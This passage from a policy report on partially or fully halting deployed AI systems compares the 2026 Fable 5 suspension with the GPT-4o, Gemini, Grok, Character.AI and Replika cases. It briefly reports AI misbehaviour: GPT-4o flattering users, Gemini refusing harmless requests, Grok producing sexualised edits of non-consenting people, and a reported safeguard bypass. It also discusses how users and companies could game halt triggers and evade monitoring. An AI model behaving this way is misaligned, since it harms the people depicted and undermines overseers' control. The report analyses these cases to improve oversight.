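The department sent its order in a confidential letter, which became public only when Bloomberg published it on 16 June. In the letter, the department cited the risk of military-intelligence use as its legal ground but did not specify which uses the models made possible or the evidence for them. No NSA assessment is public, and the public knows the Amazon report mainly through Anthropic's description and Moussouris's comments.

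The government also did not explain what had satisfied it. Lutnick wrote only that appropriate safeguards were in place. Anthropic has described the classifier that fixed the bypass in Fable 5, but that fix can't be the whole reason for the decision of 26 June, which concerned a version that lacks some of Fable 5's safeguards.

In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter released by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, four members of Congress from both parties asked whether other models had the same capability, whether Anthropic had received a chance to fix the problem, which criteria would restore access, and who would decide. They requested answers by 26 June. Without those answers, another developer can't tell which finding about its own model would bring a similar order, whereas a stock trader can look up exactly what will halt the market.

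The courts also didn't settle whether the Commerce Department had the power to restrict remote access to AI models. The law firm Mayer Brown explains in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the department had told industry in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department lacked it. A legal-technology company with staff in Canada sued on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). A halt that lasts less than three weeks can easily end before a judge rules on it, so the government could use the same legal theory again.

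### Halting a version or a capability

OpenAI's withdrawal of its flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025 was far simpler. The company gave a chronology in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was too eager to please. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version. This took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults.

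OpenAI used a quick partial remedy while it prepared a complete one. It didn't have to single out any group of users or kind of request, because the fault affected everyone and all users could go back to the same older version. The delay came before the release, when some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the measured results looked good and OpenAI went ahead. It had no formal test for flattery that could have stopped the launch.

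On 22 February 2024, Google halted one capability of its Gemini chatbot, the generation of images of people. Users had posted pictures in which Gemini gave historical figures the wrong race, including German soldiers of the Nazi era. The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024) that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had failed to allow for requests where a range was plainly wrong. He added that the model had become too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

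Google's halt blocked all Gemini images of people, a much wider category than the historically inaccurate ones that prompted it. A parent who wanted a cartoon of a firefighter lost the feature along with people asking for pictures of medieval kings. But a ban on all images of people is far easier to enforce than a ban on historically inaccurate ones, which would require the system to recognise the mistakes it was making. Google could accept the wider halt because few users depended on the feature and the rest of Gemini still worked.

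Days after the halt, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said he hoped to restore the feature within a couple of weeks, but it took six months. The feature returned at the end of August with a newer image model. Google offered it first to paying customers writing in English, and still excluded realistic pictures of identifiable people and any pictures of children.

### Halting by payment, country or age

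Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, can edit pictures on the social network X. In late December 2025 users began asking it to undress women, and in some cases children, in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days. On 9 January 2026 X limited image generation and editing through Grok's public account to paying subscribers.

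This boundary had little to do with the harm, because a subscriber can abuse a photograph as easily as anyone else. Payment does give a company a name and a card number, which may deter some people and help the police afterwards. But people could still edit images for free in Grok's separate app and website. The British government objected that X had turned making unlawful images into a premium service. On 12 January Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened a formal investigation.

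X announced stricter limits on 14 January. It said it had stopped Grok's account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for paying users. In countries where such images are illegal, it also blocked users from generating pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear. Ofcom welcomed the change but continued its investigation.

Reuters reporters then tested the Grok chatbot with clothed photographs of themselves and one another, telling it that the person shown did not consent. It produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts in mid-January and 29 of 43 in late January. Grok's public account, meanwhile, had largely stopped producing such images. X's restriction had worked there, but the same capability remained available through the chatbot.

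A limit by country has a weakness here because X has to apply it by the user's location, while the person in the photograph may live anywhere. Someone in a country without such a law could still make a picture of a woman in London without hiding their location.

Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters, restricted chat by age. On 29 October 2025 it announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. Until then, it would limit them to two hours of chat a day and lower that limit as the date approached. They could still use other features, such as making videos and stories. The company said it was responding to news reports and questions from regulators. It was also facing lawsuits from families of young users.

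The shrinking daily limit fits the theory of known deadlines well. Users with four weeks' notice might have spent every spare hour with a character they were about to lose, but the limit prevented that while still giving them time to prepare. Long notice is harder to justify when the service may be harming those users. Character.AI evidently judged that a sudden end would be worse, and whether that is right depends on how people react to losing a companion.

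Character.AI said it would identify younger users by combining its own age-estimation model with outside identity checks. If 100 of every 1,000 users were minors, a check that caught 90 percent of minors and wrongly flagged 5 percent of adults would flag 90 minors and 45 adults. A third of the people asked to prove their age would then be adults, and the 10 minors the check missed would carry on as before. Character.AI didn't publish its actual error rates with the announcement.

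### The cases side by side

Leakage here means use that continues despite the halt.

| Case | Trigger | Scope | Speed | Leakage | Reopening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Government order after a reported bypass | Foreign nationals in the order; everyone in practice | Under 5 hours from the letter | No continued access reported, but other models could do the tasks in the Amazon report | Listed organisations after two weeks; public after nearly 19 days |
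| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Complaints and OpenAI's own review | One version, for everyone | First remedy 3 days after release began; rollback took about 24 hours more | None reported after the rollback | None; the earlier version replaced it |
| Gemini images of people, February 2024 | Public complaints | One capability, for everyone | Within days of the complaints spreading | No figures published | Paying users in English after six months |
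| Grok editing, 9 January 2026 | Public outcry | Non-paying users of Grok's account on X | About two weeks after the abuse began | Large: subscribers, the separate app and the website | Replaced by stricter limits after five days |
| Grok editing, 14 January 2026 | Public outcry and official investigations | Revealing edits of real people; some images by country | About three weeks after the abuse began | Small on the public account, large in the chatbot | None announced |
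| Character.AI, November 2025 | Press reports, regulators' questions and lawsuits | Open-ended chat for under-18s | Four weeks from announcement | Minors whom the age checks missed; no figures published | None planned |

### Which boundaries held

The boundaries of a partial halt held best when they depended on something the company already controlled for every request, because the company then didn't have to guess anything about a user or judge what a request meant. OpenAI chose which version of GPT-4o its servers ran. Anthropic knew which organisations it had admitted to Mythos, and could cut off one of them or restore access to a hundred.

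Restricting access by age or nationality was harder because ordinary accounts don't reliably show either one. Character.AI gave itself four weeks to add age checks and could tolerate some mistakes. Anthropic had a few hours and faced criminal penalties, so it halted access for everyone. The time available and the tolerance for mistakes probably mattered as much as whether the company had to check age or nationality.

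The Grok paywall failed for another reason. X could tell who was paying, but some paying customers wanted to do harm. A boundary has to be easy to enforce and also separate dangerous use from safe use. The June order had a similar fault if its main purpose was to stop cyberattacks, since American criminals can break into computers as easily as foreign criminals can. The order better suits its stated purpose of keeping the model from foreign intelligence services, though they can recruit Americans or use stolen accounts.

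A capability halt targets the harm most directly, and its success depended on how broad the company made it. Google blocked every picture of a person. X tried to block only certain edits of real people, which required Grok to distinguish types of clothing, contexts and real people from fictional ones, and it kept producing edits that X meant to block. In an emergency it is safer to start by blocking a broad category and narrow it later, provided that people can manage without that category for longer than the company expects.

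The speed of a halt was more closely related to whether a replacement was available than to how serious the harm was. OpenAI had the previous version of GPT-4o ready and finished switching back to it within days. X took about three weeks to impose a serious limit on images that were illegal in many countries, even though nobody urgently needed the feature. Of the five companies' halts, only Anthropic's began with a binding legal order, and it was also the fastest once the company had decided to act.

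### Halts that nobody reported

The publicized cases from these five companies are a poor sample of AI halts, because reporters write about a halt when it angers many users, follows a scandal or starts a political fight. If a developer blocks a new kind of misuse and removes the block a day later, hardly anyone outside the company hears about it. The telecommunications company's loss of access to Mythos is a rare known example of a quiet halt, and it came to light through an anonymous source in reports about a much larger dispute. Quiet halts may be far more common and more successful than public ones.

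The bias can also run the other way, because a halt that fails to block some use looks like a success if nobody notices. Outsiders could count Grok's pictures because many appeared in public, but they can't count the minors who passed Character.AI's age checks or the people who sent Fable 5 requests through a forgotten connection. Companies also write most of the chronologies, and they usually start them when they recognised the problem. OpenAI looks quick in a chronology that starts on Sunday, but slower in one that starts with the testers' doubts before launch.

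None of these cases shows how much harm the halt prevented. Nobody knows whether, without the halt, a foreign spy or criminal would have used Fable 5 to break into anything between 12 June and 1 July. An absence of such attacks would not show that the halt worked, because there may have been none to prevent.

Stock exchanges record every trading halt, including routine ones, so researchers can compare bad days with ordinary ones. AI developers could keep a similar register of every restriction they impose, with its trigger, scope, start time, known leaks and reopening date, so that researchers could compare ordinary halts with famous ones. Developers could delay publication where details would help an attacker.

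## What happened to people who lost access to an AI system

Programmers who lost an AI model have so far lost little measurable output. Users of companion chatbots have shown clear signs of distress, at least in their online posts. The evidence comes from studies of a few natural experiments, in which a government or company suddenly withdrew a system. None of these studies measured how much harm the withdrawal prevented.

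### Programmers during Italy's ChatGPT ban

On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT because it saw no legal basis for collecting personal data on a large scale to train the system. OpenAI cut off users in Italy and restored access on 28 April. Researchers compared Italian programmers with those in nearby countries, using records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code and every public change is dated.

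*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), the earliest study, came out while the ban was still in force. It compared over 8,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France, and reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50 percent in the first two working days. That figure covers only releases, meaning finished versions of a program that anyone can download, and only users who listed a company or other organisation on their profile. About 2.4 percent of those users published a release on a given day, and the ban cut this by 1.2 percentage points. Their total activity on GitHub did not change significantly, and releases recovered after the second day.

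Kreitmeir and Raschky's later version, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), reached different results with data on more than 36,000 people and Spain added to the comparison group. They measured whether each person did any productive work on GitHub on a given day, and found no significant overall change during the first four working days of the ban. But Italians closed about a third fewer issues, the reported bugs and small tasks that make up routine work. Users with newer accounts became about 8 percent more likely to do productive work, though the statistical evidence for this is weak, and project owners accepted more of their suggested changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suspect that ChatGPT's faulty code had been wasting beginners' time, but they can't rule out that ChatGPT was simply a distraction.

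In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) found nearly the opposite for beginners. They matched Italian users with similar users in France and Portugal and followed them for 16 weeks, from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it. During the ban, Italians created 6.4 percent fewer new projects, code changes and proposed changes combined. The newest quarter of users created 15.2 percent less and had not fully recovered four weeks after ChatGPT returned, while more experienced users showed no significant loss. Italians also took up 8.4 percent fewer new programming languages, though this result is only marginally significant.

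| Study | Comparison countries | Period of the ban covered | Overall output | Newer users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 version | Austria, France | First two working days | No significant change, but half as many releases by users with an affiliation | No significant change in releases |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 version | Austria, France, Spain | First four working days | No significant change | Up about 8 percent |
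| Bonabi and colleagues | France, Portugal | All four weeks | Down 6.4 percent | Down 15.2 percent |

Bonabi and colleagues argue that a few days are too short to see the effect on software projects. That can't be the whole explanation, because they estimate a fall of 7.9 percent in the first week alone. Some of the loss they report may also belong to a decline that had already begun. Relative to the comparison group, Italian output was about 6 percent higher seven and eight weeks before the ban than in the week just before it. Those differences are not statistically significant, but they are as large as the reported effect. Together, the studies suggest that losing ChatGPT in 2023 reduced programmers' overall output by between zero and about 6 percent.

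Many Italians also tried to get around the block. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that Google searches for VPNs, which hide a user's location, rose by 52 points on a 100-point index on the first working day, then faded over three days. Use of Tor bridges, hard-to-block entry points to an anonymous network, rose by about 9 percent over the week. If people got through, estimates of the loss would be too low. Bonabi and colleagues looked only at the first week because they thought few people would have set up a VPN by then, but the search data suggest that people started looking for one immediately.

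The studies also disagree about which alternatives were available. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that the rival chatbots Claude and Bard were still accessible. Bonabi and colleagues reply that Bard reached Europe only in July 2023 and Claude in May 2024, which would leave fewer substitutes. Both studies agree that programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, a tool that completes code as they type.

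Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues found in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* that the ban reduced the stock-market value of small and newly established Italian companies more than that of others. Investors seem to have expected the ban to hurt these companies more, though the actual harm may have differed. Financial analysts based in Italy also issued fewer forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same firm.

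This evidence all concerns much weaker AI. In early 2023 ChatGPT answered questions in a chat window, and a programmer had to copy the code across and make it work. By 2026 programmers were handing whole tasks to agents, so losing every such tool would probably harm their work far more than the Italian figures suggest. Even for the older systems, natural experiments tend to give low estimates. In the review *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) report productivity gains of 20 to 60 percent in controlled trials and 15 to 30 percent in field experiments, but generally less in natural experiments. They attribute the smaller gains to the difficulty of fitting AI into real work. The estimates would also shrink because people who lose a tool outside a laboratory can look for a substitute or a way around the restriction.

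### Nineteen days without Fable 5

The June 2026 suspension removed Fable 5 for all users but left its closest substitute, the older Opus 4.8, available. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) used the suspension to test whether Fable 5 had helped programmers finish more work than Opus 4.8. Fable 5 had solved 80.0 percent of the real programming problems in the SWE-Bench Pro test, and Opus 4.8 had solved 69.2 percent.

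Hua counted pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code that are either merged or rejected. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, can add a line naming the model used, so Hua could find 297 developers who had opened a pull request with Fable 5 during its first three days. Hua compared them with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. The main measure was the share of pull requests merged within a week. Hua used a difference-in-differences calculation to estimate how much that share changed, relative to the comparison group, when Fable 5 disappeared and when it came back.

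The share of pull requests that were merged hardly changed. It was 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available, with a 95 percent interval from −1.4 to +4.3. A team that opened 100 pull requests would have merged one or two fewer during the suspension, and a loss of more than about four is unlikely. The developers also kept opening pull requests at about the same rate, with 4.8 a day before Fable 5 came out, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 afterwards.

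The merge rate is a weak measure, though. These developers were already merging about 93 percent of their pull requests before Fable 5 existed, so a better model had little room to raise the figure. In a sample of about 2,000 pull requests, developers merged 95 percent of the accepted ones themselves, and 90 percent of the sample had no approval from anyone else. A merge therefore shows that the developer was satisfied, but not that the code was good or how long it took. Hua also got a larger estimate, 3.6 points, when counting every pull request and weighting each developer equally. That was the only version of the suspension analysis with a statistically significant gain in the merge rate, and it suggests that the typical developer may have lost more than the heaviest users did.

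The sample is also small, since only 84 of the developers opened a pull request with a Claude line during the suspension. The developers had used Fable 5 for just three days, too little time to reorganise their work around it, and a halt after six months might hurt more. Hua also studied 1,208 developers who moved to newer models in five ordinary upgrades, which eases some of these worries. Their merge rate changed by −0.9 points, with an interval from −1.9 to +0.2.

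Hua thinks the most likely explanation is that programmers mostly give agents work the older model can already do. If so, halting the newest model does little harm to everyday programming, provided a slightly weaker one is available in the same tool on the same day. This is not evidence about the effects of halting every model at once. A count of merged pull requests would also barely reflect the loss of the work for which Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were unusual, such as helping a security team find flaws in its own software.

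With a closer substitute, less harm would be needed to justify a total halt. In the earlier example of a service worth $10 million a day, the threshold was $37 million of harm a day when the fallback model kept 80 percent of the value. If the fallback kept 95 percent, the threshold would be about $9 million. Merge rates can't show whether Opus 4.8 was that good a replacement, but a developer could estimate how much value a fallback keeps for its own customers by moving a small random sample of them to it for a week before any emergency.

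### Where Fable 5's users went

Most of the developers Hua followed moved to an older Anthropic model, Opus 4.8. During the first three days, 82 percent of their Claude pull requests named Fable 5. During the suspension, under 1 percent named Fable 5 and 75 percent named Opus 4.8. After Fable 5 returned, 27 percent named it.

Much of that last number may be due to something other than a lasting loss of trust. Anthropic at first capped subscribers' use of Fable 5. Also, pull requests with one developer's custom signature, which left out the model's name, made up more than a quarter of the group's Claude pull requests in July. Among the pull requests that named a model, about 41 percent named Fable 5.

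Evidence on whether users moved to rival companies is much weaker. The blog post *Quantitative Analysis* tracked traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models from many companies. Anthropic's share fell from 20.7 percent in the week of Fable 5's release to 17.6 percent in the last week of June. The share of the Chinese open-weight GLM models rose to 6.7 percent. The post puts GLM's earlier share at zero, but its daily figures imply nearly 2 percent.

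GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June at about a tenth of Fable 5's price, so it would probably have gained users even without the suspension. OpenRouter's totals also can't show whether the same people switched, and its customers are probably not typical, because they chose a service built for changing models. Some users may have moved to a model that no developer can halt, but the figures don't show how many did so because of the order.

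### When Replika's companions changed

People who have grown attached to a particular chatbot may not accept a replacement, however capable it is, whereas a programmer can finish a task with a different model. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika, an app that offers an AI friend or partner, to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Replika tightened its age checks and removed erotic role play for users worldwide. Companions that had taken part in it now answered, "let's change the subject". On 24 March the company let users who had joined before 1 February get their old companions back.

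*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023, using software that sorts text by tone and emotion. Negative posts rose from 23 a day to 141 after the update. But people were also posting about four times as much, so the share of negative posts is a fairer measure. That share rose by 11 percentage points, whereas it had fallen by 1 point over the same weeks of 2022, giving a difference-in-differences estimate of 12 points. Negative posts stayed unusually common for nearly a month, and a different Replika update that June produced no such rise.

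This is good evidence that the change upset forum users. It is weaker evidence for De Freitas and colleagues' claim that users' mental health deteriorated, because software that detects sadness in a post can't diagnose its author. The people who posted in February may also have differed from those who posted in January, since a bad update attracts complaints from customers who normally say nothing. Some were angry at losing a feature they had paid for. The posts end in February, so they can't show whether restoring the old companions helped.

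The most alarming accounts are anecdotes. Some users wrote that they were "in crisis", and forum moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. These posts show that some people were suffering and that moderators took it seriously, but nobody established how many were in danger or whether anyone came to harm.

De Freitas and colleagues also asked 120 users to imagine permanently losing various things. On a 100-point scale of mourning, a pet scored 75, Replika 64 and a favourite brand 47. The volunteers came from Replika's own online communities, and people often predict their feelings badly, so the ranking is more useful than the exact scores.

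### GPT-4o and thirty other withdrawals

People can also become attached to AI systems that aren't sold as companions. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and many users protested that they had lost a friend. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying users, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports that studies of the online reaction to the 2025 removal found grief and disappointment as well as practical complaints. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) notes that De Freitas and colleagues have since used the GPT-5 launch as a second natural experiment. People who campaign to save a model are those who care most about it, so their messages can't show how the average user felt.

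Do and colleagues looked for a more general pattern in 30 cases, on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026, in which a company changed or ended people's relationships with an AI. For each case, they used Reddit posts to project how a community's language would have developed without the change, using other communities to account for general trends. Immediately after the changes, expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts all increased. The increases tended to be larger when the company removed more of what sustained the relationship and, for several measures, when it offered little help with the transition.

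Do and colleagues' choice of cases probably makes the average look worse than it is. Unless users lost access completely, the study included a change only if it drew a documented negative reaction, which leaves out changes that nobody minded. The study also measured what communities posted, so a rise in suicidal language doesn't show whether more people attempted suicide. Such a rise is still a serious enough warning that a company should have crisis support ready before it withdraws an AI companion.

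For graduated shutdown, the more important finding is that a small technical change can cause users great personal loss. Replika users could still talk to their companions, yet some mourned them as if they had gone. A developer that ranks restrictions by how much of the service stays available would rate this one as mild. For companion services, it would do better to rank them by how much they disrupt users' relationships with their companions.

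Warning people seems to help. Do and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people who knew in advance that an AI interaction would end felt less loss than people cut off suddenly, especially if they were strongly attached. This is a point in favour of the four weeks' notice Character.AI gave teenagers.

### Costs counted, benefits unknown

These studies measured what users lost because it was easy to see. Thousands of programmers leave dated public records, and upset customers write posts. The benefits of a halt are harder to measure because they are harms that didn't happen, often to people who never used the system. Nobody has estimated, for example, how many children the Replika change kept away from sexual content. Counting only the measured effects would make nearly every halt look like a mistake, but the lack of a measurement is no reason to assume that the benefit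 was large.

Losing access to a companion app might even benefit the people upset by the loss. Do and colleagues describe mixed research on these apps, including an experiment in which heavier chatbot use was associated with more loneliness and dependence. Someone who loses a companion could feel worse in the first month and better a year later, or never recover. Finding out which happens would require a study that followed the same people for much longer.

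To find out whether a halt reduced misuse, researchers would need counts of misuse on the halted model and on the models people could switch to. Suppose attackers make 200 misuse attempts a week on a model before a halt, and 350 on its fallback and rival models combined. During the halt, attempts on the first model drop to zero and those on the others rise to 490. The developer would see 200 fewer attempts on the halted model, but total attempts would fall by only 60. The halt could still be worthwhile if the other models are less useful to attackers. If 10 percent of attempts succeed on the halted model and 4 percent on the others, successful attempts fall from 34 a week to about 20. No single company could calculate this, because its rivals hold the rest of the data.

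Flagged requests would also have to be counted the same way throughout. Anthropic added a new classifier when Fable 5 returned, so more flagged requests in July might only show that the company had become better at spotting them. Running the new classifier over stored requests from June would make the counts comparable, but Anthropic stores business customers' requests for only 30 days, so those from 9 to 12 June would have expired less than two weeks after the model came back.

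Researchers outside the companies could look for effects on crime victims. If a halt blocks help with breaking into computers but leaves everything else running, they could compare the change in break-ins with the change in a crime the halt shouldn't affect, such as telephone fraud. They would need to know when each break-in began, because victims often don't discover one until months later.

Rare disasters would remain hard to study even with perfect records. If attackers used a model for a serious attack twice a month on average, about 1.3 such attacks would be expected in any 19 days, and there would be a 28 percent chance of none even if the halt had no effect. Failed break-ins and blocked requests are common enough for researchers to measure the halt's effect on them within weeks, but researchers would first have to check that these events rise and fall with serious attacks.

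## How halts can be gamed

People game a halt when they get round it, keep it from starting, or set it off for their own benefit. People who rush to act before a halt only because they fear losing access are not gaming it. A trader who sells early for fear of a halt would prefer to have no halt rule, while someone who sets off a halt on purpose needs the rule to profit. Both push the measured quantity towards the level that triggers the halt, so researchers can often tell them apart only by what they do afterwards.

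### Investors who pushed prices to the limit

The best evidence of gaming comes from China's Shenzhen Stock Exchange, where most stocks could rise or fall by no more than 10 percent a day. *Daily Price Limits and Destructive Market Behavior* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2017) used the exchange's account records for 2012 to 2015, when ordinary stocks closed at the upper limit 21,005 times. It sorted individual investors by the size of their holdings, with the largest investors holding more than 10 million yuan (roughly $1.6 million).

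On days when a stock closed at its upper limit, these large investors together bought 0.69 percent of its tradable shares, then sold 0.51 percent the next day. Investors with less than 5 million yuan sold on the first day and bought on the second.

This paid in Shenzhen and Shanghai because a stock that had closed at the limit opened 2.44 percent higher the next morning, compared with similar stocks. Its price peaked a day later and then fell, and after 120 trading days it was 1.21 percent below its close on the limit day. The fall was steeper when large investors had bought more.

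A daily price limit lets speculators profit by pushing a stock up to the limit, because it hides what the stock is worth. Suppose the limit is 10 percent and good news makes a $100 share worth $108. If speculators buy enough to push the price to $110, it can't go any higher that day, and other investors can't tell whether the news justified a rise of 10 percent or 20. Some of them will pay $112 the next morning, and the speculators sell to them. The speculators don't need to conspire, because each can see the price climbing and guess that others will join in.

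On average, someone who bought at the limit price and sold at the next opening gained about 2.44 percent, or 24,400 yuan per million, before trading costs and relative to similar stocks. The attempt could also lose money, because stocks that rose by 9 to 10 percent without reaching the limit opened an average of 0.51 percent lower the next day. On these averages, buying near the limit was profitable if the chance of closing at the limit was above 0.51 ÷ (2.44 + 0.51), or about 17 percent. Making a profit was probably harder in practice, since few people want to sell a stock they expect to open higher.

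Large investors might have been selling to people who chase any rising price, with or without a limit. Chen and colleagues tested this on 119 stocks of troubled companies whose limit the exchange cut from 10 to 5 percent. Investors could foresee the cut two or three months ahead from the companies' published losses, so the cut itself was not news. Before the cut, large investors who bought on a day when the price rose more than 5 percent bought a little more the next day. Afterwards, they bought on the day a stock reached its 5 percent limit and sold the next day. The later fall in price grew by about 17 percentage points. The tighter limit was supposed to prevent large moves, but it made daily rises of more than 4 percent more common.

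This is strong evidence that the limit changed how large investors traded, but weaker evidence of deliberate manipulation, because Chen and colleagues studied groups of accounts and did not try to identify manipulators. They found no similar pattern at the lower limit, where speculators would have had to bet on a fall, which was difficult and expensive in China. The strategy also depends on inexperienced buyers. Gao, Jiang and colleagues later traced day-to-day price momentum to new investors, and found it in several emerging markets but rarely in developed ones.

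### Users at the edges of a partial halt

When a partial halt cuts off some users of a model but not others, those who lose access can gain by lying about who they are, which they couldn't in a total shutdown.

| What the halt limits | How a user might cross the boundary | What it costs to guard |
|---|---|---|
| User group | Claim to belong to an exempt group | Genuine members wait while the developer vets them |
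| Domain | Describe the work as belonging to a permitted field | The developer has to learn what customers do with the answers |
| Capability | Present a forbidden task as a harmless one | More false alarms |
| Place | Appear to be somewhere else | Travellers and people who use privacy tools lose access |
| Rate | Divide the work among several accounts | Everyone has to prove their identity |
| One company's model | Switch to a rival or an open-weight model | Companies have to share information or halt together |

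Each exemption spares some honest users but gives an attacker another identity to claim. Suppose a developer halts a feature but exempts hospitals, security firms and universities, with a separate check for each. If a false claim has a 10 percent chance of passing each check, an attacker who tries all three has about a 27 percent chance of passing at least one. It would be safer to use a single good check for all exempt users than three hurried ones.

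An attacker can get around a per-account rate limit by opening more accounts, so the limit's strength depends on the price of a new account. If the cap is 50 requests an hour and he needs to make 1,000 in an hour, he needs 20 accounts, which cost $400 at $20 each. If every account also required an identity check that cost $500 to fake, the 20 accounts would cost him more than $10,000, while an honest customer would go through the check once.

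Many people who get around a halt mean no harm. Italians who looked for ways around the ChatGPT ban in 2023 mostly seem to have wanted to keep using it, and a small clinic missing from a list of exempt hospitals might well claim to be a hospital. A developer that treated every false claim as an attack would punish people it had meant to protect. If many ordinary customers make false claims, the exemption is probably too narrow.

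Dividing work among several companies is harder to detect than dividing it among accounts at one company, because each company sees only a part, which may look harmless. The companies could compare records of suspended users, though users would lose some privacy.

### Companies that measure themselves

A company has more ways to game a halt than its users do, because it usually does the measuring. Suppose a feature must stop when a safety classifier flags 2 percent of requests, and the figure has reached 2.1 percent. If the company makes the classifier less sensitive, the figure might drop to 1.6 percent even though users are sending the same requests. The company may have a good reason for the change, such as reducing false alarms, so an outsider would struggle to prove that it had gamed the trigger.

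Companies also have reasons to describe an incident as mild, or not to look for one. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require a company to report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, so a company that investigates less would have to report fewer incidents.

Suppose a company earns $10 million a day from a model and expects a report to bring a 50 percent chance of a ten-day halt. Reporting would cost it $50 million on average. If it stayed silent for 60 days past the deadline and the government found out, the bill's maximum fine of $2 million a day would come to $120 million. Counting only the fine, silence is cheaper if the chance of discovery is below 42 percent. The bill gives companies some reason to come forward, since officials would have to consider voluntary disclosure when setting a fine. But it also forgives trivial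 violations that a company corrects within 30 days of discovery, which gives companies a reason to call their violations trivial.

A company that chooses its own restriction can also pick the one that costs it least. It might cap free accounts, which bring in little money, even when most of the dangerous requests come from paying customers. It would appear to have acted, and officials might be less inclined to demand more. A regulator could prevent this by setting in advance which restriction applies at each level of severity, though the company would then have even more reason to dispute the level.

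### The dispute over perplexity

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed publicly about whether a single number could serve as a limit on how capable AI models become. The limit would apply to developing new models, but anyone choosing a trigger for halting a deployed model faces the same problem.

The number is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage it has not seen before and gives a probability to each word fragment that might come next. Its loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the fragment that did come next, and

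perplexity = *e*^loss

A perplexity of 2 means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely fragments. A better model has a lower perplexity.

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, made the case for the measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November. He argues that the various methods of building AI mostly draw on intelligence that comes from training a model to predict a very large body of data. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70. Pachocki proposes that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they can understand and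 monitor AI behaviour well enough.

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that perplexity has remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Perplexity also reflects improvements in training methods, which a limit on computing power would miss. A staff member at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, made this second point in a personal comment quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026).

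Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 describes all three in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). Loss covers only pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, so it does not measure gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage when developers reward the model for good results. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

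Kaplan also argues that the measure is easy to game. Companies normally want a low loss, but a company approaching a limit would want a higher one. It could avoid the limit while giving up almost nothing, by changing its training so that the reported loss got worse but the model stayed just as capable. He worries too that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may carry a greater risk of models acting against people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement-learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

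Companies can't yet compare their scores either, because each uses private code of its own for the test, according to *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), an article in The Rupture Brief. A loss of 0.76 at OpenAI may mean something quite different from 0.76 at Anthropic.

The comparison of GPT-4.5 and o3 is the strongest part of Kaplan's reply because it shows that a limit on loss alone could stop the wrong model even if every company were honest. But Pachocki had not proposed relying on loss alone, so their positions are closer than they first appear. Besides loss, Kaplan wants companies to track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Distorting all of these at once would be harder, but a company could still distort any one of them, for example by testing a model without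 the tools that customers will give it.

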